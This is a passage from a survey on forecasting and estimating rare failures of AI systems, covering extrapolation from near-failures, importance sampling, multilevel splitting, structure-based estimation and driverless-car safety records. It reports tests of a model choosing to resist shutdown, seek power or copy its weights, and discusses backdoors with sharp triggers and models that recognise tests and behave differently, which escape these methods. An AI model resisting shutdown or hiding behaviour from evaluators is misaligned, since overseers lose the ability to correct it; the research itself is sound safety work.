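Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts and 107 questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. Some questions tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would try to avoid being taken offline, for example by resisting a temporary shutdown for an update. Others tested whether it would seek more power, or copy its weights or other important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model would choose the misaligned answer under a given system prompt.

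The average error in the worst-case probability was 0.05 for the Gumbel method and 0.12 for the log-normal method. When no system prompt in the test made the misaligned answer more likely than the other one, the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18, so the Gumbel method's advantage was modest. It almost disappeared when the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions. The Gumbel method was far better for behaviour frequency, with an error of about one order of magnitude, compared with four for the log-normal method.

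Failures on these questions are easy to forecast because a model choosing between two answers often gives the wrong one a noticeable probability. Choosing an answer on a test also differs from doing something harmful over many steps, and the paper warns that the two might not match.

Both sets of experiments covered deployments at most about 1,000 times as large as the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries, since this only requires extending the same line. Nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. One day of ChatGPT use in June 2025 was 2.6 million times as large as a test of 1,000 queries, which is more than twice the tested range in orders of magnitude.

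### Where the errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out why the forecasts go wrong. They split the error for the worst query into a rank term, a curvature term, an occupancy term and a remainder:

forecast − actual = rank + curvature − occupancy + remainder

The rank term comes from chance in the test. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 level, but in any given test that score may be more or less extreme. Its actual rarity averages one in 1,780 on a logarithmic scale. The tenth-highest score averages about one in 105, much closer to its assumed one in 100. The line therefore tends to be too steep at the top, and the forecast too high.

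Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the size of this bias for a perfectly straight tail. With ten points and a deployment 100 times as large as the test, the forecast is on average right for a deployment 4.6 times as large as the one being forecast. In the worked example, this would raise the forecast for 100,000 queries from 0.017 to about 0.04. Jones and colleagues, who used forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack queries, also found that their forecasts were slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

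A developer can remove the average bias by assigning slightly different rarities to the ten points, but the scatter around the average remains even if the tail is exactly straight. Schwarzer and Niekum describe over-prediction as the favourable direction for safety in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of the work. That is true for a single decision about one model, but the size of the margin depends on the test, the deployment and the shape of the tail, so it is hard to rely on.

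The curvature term appears when the real tail bends away from the line. The normal distribution has such a tail, even though its maximum also follows the Gumbel pattern in very large samples. One value in 100 lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 lies more than 3.09 above it. A straight line through those two points gives 4.62 for one in 100,000, but the true figure is 4.26. For one in a billion, it gives 7.7 instead of 6.0. The theorem therefore does not rule out large errors when the line is extended far beyond the data. The forecast is too high if the tail is thinner than an exponential and too low if it is heavier.

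The remainder is small for tails that are close to exponential. For power-law tails, or scores with a fixed upper limit, the remainder can be as large as the rank term no matter how many queries the test contains.

### A failure mode the test misses

The occupancy term matters most for failures without precursors. It arises when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low.

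Suppose that 3 inputs in 100,000 belong to a separate failure mode, and that the model gives a harmful answer to them nine times out of ten. A test of 1,000 inputs misses the mode with probability

(1 − 0.00003)^1000 ≈ 97%

while a deployment of 100,000 inputs contains it with probability

1 − (1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ 95%

If the other inputs behave as in the worked example, the forecast is 0.017, the same as if the mode did not exist. But the worst query in deployment would usually have a probability of 0.9, and the expected number of harmful answers would be about 2.8 instead of 0.13.

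Correcting the forecast afterwards cannot fix this, because the test scores are the same whether or not the model has the failure mode. A developer could fit the line to part of the test data and check it against the rest, which would reveal a bend in the tail but not a failure mode absent from both parts. The Good–Turing method can estimate how common unseen kinds of input are in total, but not how badly the model would fail on them.

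A larger test would help, but slowly. It would need 100,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including the mode even once, and about 333,000 to include ten examples on average, enough for all ten points to come from the mode. A test of that size would be more than three times as large as the deployment. If a small test happened to contain one such input, its high score would tilt the line so sharply that the forecast would jump to almost 1. That forecast would also be misleading, but the developer would at least know that something was wrong.

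The missing mode is also an example of how a small distribution shift can ruin a forecast. If testers never use such inputs but real users do, the two sets of inputs differ in only 0.003% of cases. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by common statistical measures and still have extremes that are arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment. In one of their experiments, they took test queries only from the mildest family of attacks and deployment queries from the others, and the typical forecast error rose from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude.

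### Forecasts on real conversations

Schwarzer and Niekum also applied the method to WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. For prompts marked as toxic, they measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tried, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. Model size made no clear difference. In one example with 250 test prompts and 2,050 in deployment, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, although they chose that example because its error was large.

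The earlier version of the study used 5,000 test prompts, 50,000 deployment prompts and five scores from one small model. Its forecasts, by contrast, were too high on average for four of the scores: the length of the answer, its toxicity, how improbable its average word was, and a score based on offensive words much like the later one. For most of these, the reason is probably that the score has a ceiling. An answer can only be so long, for example, so the real tail flattens while the forecast line keeps rising.

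The two results are not directly comparable, since the prompts and models differed. The later tests were also much smaller, so they were more likely to miss rare kinds of prompt. Still, the results suggest that a developer cannot rely on the usual bias towards over-prediction when the inputs come from real users. The harm tested was also very mild, and a single offensive word at the start of an answer is weak evidence of how more serious failures are distributed.

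### Training the model to fit the forecast

If the tail's shape makes forecasting hard, a developer can try changing the model instead of the forecasting method. Schwarzer and Niekum repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small pretend test and a large pretend deployment. They fit the line to the pretend test, measure how far its forecast is from the highest scores in the pretend deployment, and adjust the model's weights to reduce that error.

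A model's failures can become easier to forecast because it fails more often. In one trial, training cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of failure from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower the risk on a given input.

In one experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. Most of the prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract it, and 0.32% were strings of characters that the researchers had optimized against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these strings, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords that the model had not seen in training. The typical error fell from nearly two orders of magnitude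 to about a quarter of one. Training only to lower the risk reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

Both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the much better forecasts were of a failure that had practically stopped happening. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore also tried a gentler version that changed the model as little as possible. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, where earlier attempts with the stronger version had left the model unable to reply normally.

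In the other experiment, an agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal without stepping on traps. About 0.15% of the layouts had many traps, so a test of 96 layouts usually contained none of them and a deployment of 1,920 contained about three. The new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as the factor of 15 from ordinary training on the task. After a simple correction to the forecasts, the reduction was a factor of 52 with the new training and 26 with ordinary training.

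In both experiments, the training data included the rare kind of input. The new passwords and layouts tested whether the improvement carried over to fresh examples of the same kinds, but the study did not test kinds that were absent from training. A developer who has never seen a failure mode cannot use this method to make it follow the same pattern as the others. The method seems most useful for a developer who already knows the main kinds of failure and has to make many forecasts from small tests.

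### Which failures have usable near-failures

A developer who can read a model's token probabilities will find a non-zero score for nearly every input. In the missing-mode example, all 1,000 test inputs could have had non-zero scores. These scores are statistical precursors only if the highest-scoring inputs in the test fail for the same reason as the worst inputs in use.

Failures to refuse harmful requests seem to meet this condition best. Differently worded requests test the same safety training to different degrees, and the probabilities of failure spread over many orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording can change the probability by several orders of magnitude. A single wording is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will fail to refuse a request, but a varied test will contain many degrees of near-failure. The probability that a model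 chooses a misaligned answer also seems to vary gradually across system prompts.

A failure with a sharp trigger produces no near-failures. The model that fails every time on one input in a million has no raised scores on the others. A model with the planted backdoor described earlier would get exactly the same forecast as the original model. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its scores measure only its behaviour in tests.

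Whether this method works for AI agents on long tasks is an open question. An agent might cause a disaster through twenty actions that each look reasonable, so a developer would need a score for how close the whole sequence came to disaster. None of these experiments had such a score for language-model agents. The method also requires the developer to define the failure in advance, so it cannot forecast a failure mode that nobody has thought of.

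Testers can search for missing failure modes by optimizing inputs until the model fails. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find failures too rare to occur in use, and may miss others because it covered the wrong inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the search also doesn't give the probability of the failures it finds, so testers don't know how often to expect them.

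Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could also keep scoring queries after release, refitting the line as they arrive to estimate how much longer the system can run at low risk. Users would then supply the kinds of input that the original test lacked. This could protect against a catastrophe only if the first input of a new kind caused a near-failure and the developer acted before the next input of that kind.

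## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to sample

Extrapolating from near-failures requires an elicitation probability for every test query, and many of these probabilities are too small to measure by counting harmful answers. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by calculating the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. Engineers and physicists have long used methods that can estimate a one-in-a-billion probability from a few thousand simulations, and researchers have adapted several of them to language models since 2024.

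### Rare outputs and rare inputs

If a share P(x) of all queries are x, and the model answers x harmfully with probability p(x), its overall failure rate is the sum over all possible queries of

P(x) × p(x)

A failure can be rare because p(x), the probability that the model fails on query x, is small for every query, or because queries with a large p(x) seldom arrive. The two cases can have the same overall failure rate but need different methods. To study rare outputs, a tester fixes the query and estimates p(x). To study rare inputs, a tester usually makes the model's answers deterministic, so that p(x) is either 0 or 1, and estimates how often a query from a specified source makes the model fail.

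An estimate of p(x), the probability that a model fails on a particular request x, can't replace an estimate of how often it fails across a distribution of requests, or vice versa. Even if p(x) is below 10^-9 for each of 1,000 dangerous requests, its value for the next request is still unknown. Estimating the failure rate across requests requires an exact description of the distribution they come from, which is easy to write for strings of random characters but not for the questions of a billion people.

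### Sampling from a substitute

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by sampling from a process in which the event is common and then correcting for the difference. Suppose the model gives answer y with probability p(y), and let h(y) be 1 if y is harmful and 0 if not. The probability of a harmful answer is

μ = Σ p(y) h(y)

Now take a substitute that gives answer y with probability q(y). Multiplying and dividing by q(y) changes nothing:

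μ = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y)

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the substitute. To estimate it, the tester samples answers from the substitute, adds up p(y)/q(y) for the harmful ones, and divides the sum by the total number of samples. For a language model, p(y) and q(y) are easy to calculate because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

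Suppose a model answers a request harmfully once in a million tries, and the substitute makes every harmful answer 100,000 times as likely. One in ten of the substitute's answers is then harmful, and each harmful answer is weighted by 1/100,000. A thousand samples would contain about 100 harmful answers, so the estimate would be (100 × 1/100,000) / 1,000, or one in a million. The standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Plain sampling from the original model would need about 110 million answers to be as precise.

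The method can badly underestimate the risk if the substitute rarely produces one kind of failure. Suppose the one-in-a-million risk consists of two kinds of harmful answer, the first with a probability of 2 × 10^-7 and the second with 8 × 10^-7. The substitute raises the probability of the first kind to 10% but lowers that of the second to 10^-9. A thousand samples will again contain about 100 harmful answers, all of the first kind. The estimate will be 2 × 10^-7, which is five times too low, but its standard error will look as small as before.

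Averaged over many runs, the estimate is still correct, but only because about one run in a million would include an answer of the second kind. That answer would count as 800, and that run's estimate of the risk would be 80%. If the substitute never produced an answer of the second kind, the average would also be wrong.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into these two parts. With N samples, the variance of the estimate relative to μ² is

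(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

where r is the share of the substitute's answers that are harmful. The quantity χ² measures how much the mix of harmful answers from the substitute differs from the mix in the original model. It is zero in the first example and about 64 million in the second. For a standard error of 10%, the bad substitute would need 64 billion samples, 640 times as many as plain sampling.

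A tester can't detect the problem from the samples, because all 100 harmful answers in the bad run have the same weight, as they would with a perfect substitute. Drawing a tenth of the samples from the original model caps each answer's weight at ten. This prevents absurdly high estimates, but an answer of the second kind would still turn up only once in about 12 million samples.

A good substitute is harder to find for long answers, because small differences in probability at each token multiply. If the substitute makes every token of a harmful answer 5% less likely than the original does, a 300-token answer gets a weight of nearly five million. Yang and colleagues stress that the substitute has to fail in the ways the original model would most naturally fail, so one that often fails in other ways isn't much use.

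### How often one request gets a harmful answer

Angell and colleagues had to sample up to 10,000 answers per request to find many of the failures described earlier. Sampling that much takes a lot of compute, and it can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B looked at least as safe as Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but after about 1,000 answers per request, it had given harmful answers to more of the requests than Qwen had.

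Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, with a less safe variant of each model as the substitute. They report that it matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10^-4. They also used 20 leading questions per behaviour to estimate how often two models would flatter the user or make things up. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

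The estimates could be checked only for the less rare failures. The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples per request, and the comparison left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. A request with a true probability of 10^-4 would be left out 37% of the time. Even when ten of the 10,000 answers are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand. The experiments therefore support the method down to roughly 10^-4, and below that the estimates rely on the substitute covering all the ways of failing.

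Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each, without trying to get round the safety training. For one request, on how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the most harmful rewording raised the estimated probability of failure for Microsoft's Phi-4 by a factor of 300 million, from 5 × 10^-12 to 1.5 × 10^-3.

The upper figure is credible because plain sampling of the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers about as soon as the estimates implied. Confirming the lower one would take hundreds of billions of plain samples. For the same original request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, while one rewording had an estimate of 14%. Sampling gives almost every possible answer some probability, so the method probably missed harmful answers that the model could give to the original request. The factor of 300 million could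 be much too large for the same reason. But even if the true probability of a harmful answer to the original request were one in a million, the rewording with the upper figure would have raised it by a factor of 1,500.

Angell and colleagues also used the estimates to forecast the worst case on new queries. If a share F of tested queries have a harm probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is

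1 − F^n

If 1% of the tested queries exceed the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will. The forecasts agreed well with the actual results, but the test was easy because it used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the other 70%, so the deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as the set used to forecast it. A random split would also usually put rewordings of the same request in both sets. If the tester uses only the observed shares, the formula gives a probability of zero for anything worse than the worst tested query, so forecasts for much larger deployments need a fitted tail.

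The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems. Angell and colleagues tested it on single answers from models that do not reason at length before they reply. They describe how to extend it to conversations and reasoning models, but testing conversations would also require a simulated user whose replies resemble those of real users.

### Methods from statistical physics

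Physicists often study rare events by gradually changing the probabilities. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) starts with a score s for each text the model might write. It then defines a tilted distribution, in which each text's original probability is multiplied by e^(λs) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If λ is zero, the distribution is unchanged, and as λ grows, high-scoring texts become more common.

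Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A score above 15 then has a probability of about 3 × 10^-7. Tilting a bell curve moves its centre by λ times the variance, so λ = 2.5 moves the centre from 5 to 15, and half of all samples are above 15. A tester can then correct for the tilt as in ordinary importance sampling.

Nobody can sample a whole text directly from the tilted distribution, because the score is known only once the text is finished. Dorman and colleagues instead use transition path sampling, which physicists developed to study whole trajectories, such as a ball's path from one valley to another. The program cuts a text at some point and has the model write a new ending. It usually keeps the new version if it scores higher than the old one, and sometimes if it scores lower. After enough of these steps, the texts it visits follow the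 tilted distribution.

The correction also requires the average of e^(λs) under the original model, which depends heavily on texts that the original model almost never produces. Dorman and colleagues estimate this average by combining samples from several values of λ, spaced closely enough that the scores of samples from neighboring values overlap.

The method was applied to a model with 8 million weights trained on simple children's stories. One score measured how hard the text was to read, and the other was the logarithm of the text's probability. Both scores change gradually, which makes the search easier. A dangerous action by an agent may have no such score, because most action sequences neither cause the harm nor come visibly close to it.

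Yang and colleagues' method lets someone define the failure by a yes-or-no test, such as whether an agent deleted important data, and guide the search with a separate signal that tends to accompany the failure. They too sample from a less safe variant of the model, but they can construct it without any example of the failure, which helps when the failure has never occurred. If the signal misses some of the ways in which the failure can happen, though, the variant may rarely fail in those ways, and the estimate will then be too low.

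They tested their method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10^-9, using two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. They could establish the probabilities of these events independently, which makes this a much stricter check than a comparison with 10,000 samples. One family of events concerned the presence of particular tokens and had probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7. For this family, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after counting the work of building the variant. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than 10^-7 were within about a factor of 16 of the true value, on average.

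When Yang and colleagues tried transition path sampling on their own token events, it found none of those with probabilities below about 10^-5. One reason may be that rewriting a text a bit at a time rarely reaches failures that look nothing like the current text. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and the token events are much simpler than the failures a safety tester would worry about. Still, the result shows that a method can work well for a gradual score and fail completely for an isolated event.

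### How often a dangerous input arrives

Most current work on rare inputs follows *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton used small language models with one, two or four layers and always took the most likely next token, so the only randomness was in the input. The inputs were random strings from eight sources, such as English words, hexadecimal characters or fragments of computer code. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token next.

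To establish the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each source. They then picked tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, plain sampling would almost never have produced the chosen token. The reference values for the rarest tokens are uncertain, since an event with a probability of 10^-9 would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

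Two of the methods used importance sampling. One changed how often each token appeared at each position, treating the positions as independent. The other moved through possible inputs by replacing one token at a time, so it could find combinations of tokens that mattered only together.

Wu and Hilton's other two methods extrapolated from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally on the way to an answer) on ordinary inputs, without searching for inputs that caused the event. The simpler method fitted a curve based on the normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The more elaborate one split each set of activations into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs. From 65,536 runs this gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token.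 The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

Importance sampling did better overall than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still wanted to continue with extrapolation, because importance sampling depends on finding inputs that cause the failure. If a red team cannot find one, importance sampling will probably give an estimate of zero.

The ranking also depends on how one scores an estimate. Wu and Hilton used a penalty that depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate:

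true/estimate − ln(true/estimate) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often gave for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. This adjustment is reasonable in an experiment, but a developer who knew those probabilities would not need the method.

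*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (published in July 2026) proposes a penalty that stays finite at zero. If the true probability is p and the estimate is e, the penalty is

∫ (t − p) × (t + ε)^−α dt

with t running from p to e. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they actually believe. With ε close to zero, and rescaled so that it depends only on the ratio of estimate to truth, the penalty for being wrong by a factor of ten is:

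| α | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary squared error, halved) | 0.4 | 40.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 (Wu and Hilton's penalty) | 6.7 | 1.4 |

Squared error is therefore a poor choice for catastrophic risks, because it penalizes false alarms a hundred times as heavily as equally large underestimates.

### Climbing to a rare event in steps

The same 2026 paper also introduces a new estimation method, based on multilevel splitting. Splitting replaces one very small probability with a product of moderate ones. If s is a score that rises as the system gets closer to failure, and L₁, L₂ and so on are increasing levels of that score, with failure at the last level L_K, then

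P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1})

If each factor is 0.1, nine levels give a probability of 10^-9. The tester draws 1,000 samples and sets the first level so that the top 100 are above it. The program copies those 100 until there are 1,000 again, changes each copy a little at random, and rejects any change that takes a copy back below the level. The top 100 of the new group set the second level, and so on. If the copies were fully independent, 9,000 samples would give an estimate with a standard error of about 28%, while plain sampling would need around 12 billion samples for the same standard error.

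Splitting starts new test runs from the point closest to failure that earlier runs reached, so the tester doesn't have to wait for each run to get that far from the beginning.

Splitting works only if the score rises as the system approaches failure. The intermediate levels are near-failures, so the method depends on statistical precursors, which a failure with a sharp trigger lacks. If there are two kinds of failure and the score rises towards only one of them, splitting will usually find that one and miss the other.

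Splitting is hard to apply to text because words can't be changed by small amounts. The 2026 method therefore works on the model's activations, which are numbers that can be changed slightly. It fits the activations from real inputs with a distribution that has heavier tails than the normal, then moves gradually towards the region where the model would choose the target token. The estimate applies to the fitted distribution, so it can be wrong if real activations have different tails. In the experiments, this caused some large underestimates, mostly for strings of hexadecimal characters.

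The new method, splitting, was compared with Wu and Hilton's methods on their models and data, using unadjusted estimates. When errors in both directions were penalized about equally, splitting scored best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same as the recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, the recombination method scored best because it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Without the adjustment, the input searches often returned zero, so much of importance sampling's success in the original study may have come from the adjustment.

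The evidence that recombination overestimates probabilities comes only from simple events in very small models, where the researchers could compare its estimates with the true values. A developer who relied on this bias to be cautious about a harmful behaviour in a large model would be assuming that recombination overestimates there too.

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to avoid designing the score by hand. They take examples that people or programs have labelled as failures or normal cases, turn them into lists of numbers with a neural network, and score new cases by how close they come to the failures. They calculate that estimating a probability of 10^-5 to within 10% takes about 100,000 samples with splitting and 10 million without.

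The first test asked how often small random changes to a picture of a handwritten digit would make a classifier misread it. The true failure rate averaged 0.40%. The new method's estimates were off by about 0.001 percentage points on average, while standard splitting with a hand-made score gave an average estimate of 0.96%. This is good evidence that a learned score can work better than a hand-made one, but failures that occur 0.4% of the time are common enough to measure by counting.

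The second test concerned jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues imagined a population in which a fraction η of users attack the model, and calculated

P(jailbreak) ≈ η × P(jailbreak | attack)

An automated attacker succeeded in 5% to 25% of its attempts. With η, the share of attackers, set to one in a thousand, the overall rate was between 0.005% and 0.025%. The estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The overall rate is low mostly because the researchers chose a small η. If the real share of attackers were ten times as large, the true risk would be ten times as high, and nothing in the estimate would show the error.

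Wang and colleagues also tried a second type of attack. The error was about 42% when they reused the correction factor from the first type, and 2.9% when they recalculated it using labelled examples of the new attack. Even 42% is small for rare-event estimation, where estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten. But both types of attack tried to get harmful answers from the same model, so the test is only weak evidence of how well the method would work on a failure that resembles none of its examples.

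The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the estimate is at most 20 times the true value with 95% confidence, even if the tester stops early. There is no matching limit on how far the estimate can be too low, although underestimates matter more for a catastrophe.

### Calculating the risk from inside the network

All these methods either find failures or search for them starting from something that resembles one. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the network's structure, without finding an input that causes it.

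Its example is a detector that classes an action as catastrophic if it is extreme in 20 respects at once. Researchers might identify a feature inside the model that drives each one. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, and the features are independent, all 20 are active together with probability

(1/100)^20 = 10^-40

No one could reach such a number by sampling, although ordinary inputs are enough to measure how often each feature is active.

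The estimate of 10^-40 depends almost entirely on the assumption that the features are independent. Suppose that one input in a million contains something that activates all 20 features at once, such as a detailed plan for a weapon. Each feature would still be active on about one input in a hundred, but the true probability of all 20 being active together would be at least 10^-6. A thousand ordinary inputs would probably contain no sign of this common cause, which is the failure mode that matters, so a researcher has to find it in the network's structure.

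The Center's first approach was to describe the distribution of activations in one layer, use it to calculate the distribution in the next, and continue to the output. It reported that this had not beaten importance sampling in its experiments. It also gave an example of the approach's flaw. Suppose the first layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second computes the same function again and checks that the two results agree, which they always do. A method that treats each layer separately doesn't keep track of how the first result was computed, so it treats the two results as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance that they agree.

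No efficient method can be accurate for every possible network, because the general problem is at least as hard as some that computer scientists believe to be intractable. The Center has a more modest hope. Training shapes a network step by step, so a calculation run alongside training might follow those steps and gather enough information to detect whether the model sometimes causes harm deliberately. No working method yet exists for a trained language model.

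Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) made progress on a simpler problem in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimate the average output of networks with random weights, over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Their method calculates the mean and covariances of each layer's activations, then higher-order cumulants, which describe how the distribution differs from a normal one. Tracking more cumulants takes longer but gives a more accurate estimate.

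Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε on a network with n units per layer. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², provided ε is small enough and the network's activation functions are polynomials. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, they outperformed sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the event became rarer.

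Calculation is useful for rare events because a researcher can estimate their probability without observing one. For example, if an activation follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance that it exceeds 6 is about one in a billion. But small errors in the assumed distribution matter more in the tail. If the true standard deviation were 1.1, the chance would be about 25 times as high.

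The result improves on the Center's earlier report, but random networks are the easy case. They have learned nothing, so they have no features with a common cause and no behaviour that appears only under special conditions. The Center notes that treating a trained network as random would give a terrible estimate of its chance of causing a catastrophe. The proof also assumes a fixed number of layers, and the method gets worse as networks get deeper.

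### Whether a system that hides its behaviour still makes mistakes

The Alignment Research Center claims that a system that behaves well in tests but harmfully in use would sometimes mistake a test for real use. If so, estimating very small probabilities might expose it. A harmless system would almost never carry out a complicated catastrophic plan by accident, so even a tiny probability of doing so in a test would distinguish a harmful system from a harmless one. Even an inaccurate estimate would be enough if it were clearly higher than a harmless system's.

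Suppose the system takes a test for real use with probability m, and acts harmfully with probability a whenever it believes the use is real. It then acts harmfully in tests at a rate of

m × a

and in real use at a rate close to a. If m is one in a thousand and a is one in a million, the rate in tests is one in a billion. A method that could detect this would show that something was wrong, but it would not give the rate in use, because the same one in a billion could come from an a of one in a thousand and an m of one in a million. To forecast the failure rate, the developer would also have to know how good the system is at recognizing tests.

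Detector errors can also hide the difference. If the program that checks for catastrophic actions wrongly flags one in a million harmless actions, false alarms will outnumber real ones by a thousand to one. The Center acknowledges this problem. It also acknowledges that the argument fails if some catastrophic actions can't be detected and the system knows which ones. This could happen when a weaker model checks a much stronger one.

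The most serious exception is a failure triggered by an input that testers cannot produce. A system might fail only when it receives the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts someone will solve, or evidence of a future event that it can predict and the testers cannot. The system would be unlikely to mistake a test for that signal, so m could be effectively zero. The planted backdoors described earlier show that a network can contain such a trigger, although nobody has shown that ordinary training produces one.

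The argument therefore seems plausible for a system that uses general clues to judge whether it is being tested, and weak for one that misbehaves only after a specific signal. AI developers and outside researchers have reported that some models can recognize tests and sometimes behave differently when they do. Test recognition also limits the other methods. Even if importance sampling gave the exact probability of a harmful answer to every test query, the resulting estimate could be far too low for real use, because the method corrects for chance in the answers but not for clues in the queries. Using recorded queries from real users would remove some of those clues. For an agent, the tester would also have to simulate the files, programs and people around it well enough that the model could not distinguish the simulation from real use.

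## Evidence from driverless cars and language models in use

When a system is in use, its inputs come from real people and any harm it does is real, so nobody has to make a test look convincing. To estimate a failure rate from records of use, a forecaster needs to know how many times the system failed and how much people used it. Driverless cars have the best records of both, because American operators must report crashes to the federal road safety regulator and some also publish their mileage.

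### How many miles a safety claim needs

Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher. By the rule of three, the cars would need about 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

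It takes far more driving to measure the fatality rate than to put a limit on it. An estimate within 20% of the true rate requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Milder outcomes are more common and need less driving:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event | Miles needed to measure the rate within 20% |
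|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Using the same approach, driverless cars that were 20% safer than human drivers would typically need to drive about five billion miles before the difference in deaths was statistically significant. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone.

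Derek Jones objected on a mailing list that the test fleet need not be limited to 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet of that size is a deployment, and at the human fatality rate about 96 people would die while the evidence accumulated. Strigini (2025) defended the original argument in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post in the same discussion, and pointed out that the argument assumes the cars and their use do not change. That assumption would be hard to defend over 14 years.

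### What Waymo's record settles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 220.6 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of March 2026. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The number of crashes behind each percentage follows from the rates and reductions on Waymo's safety site:

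| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 371 | 66 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% | 83% to 99% |

If crashes are independent and the human rate is exact, the intervals rule out luck as the explanation for any of the three reductions. But the serious-injury rate itself is uncertain by a factor of 14 because it is based on only three crashes.

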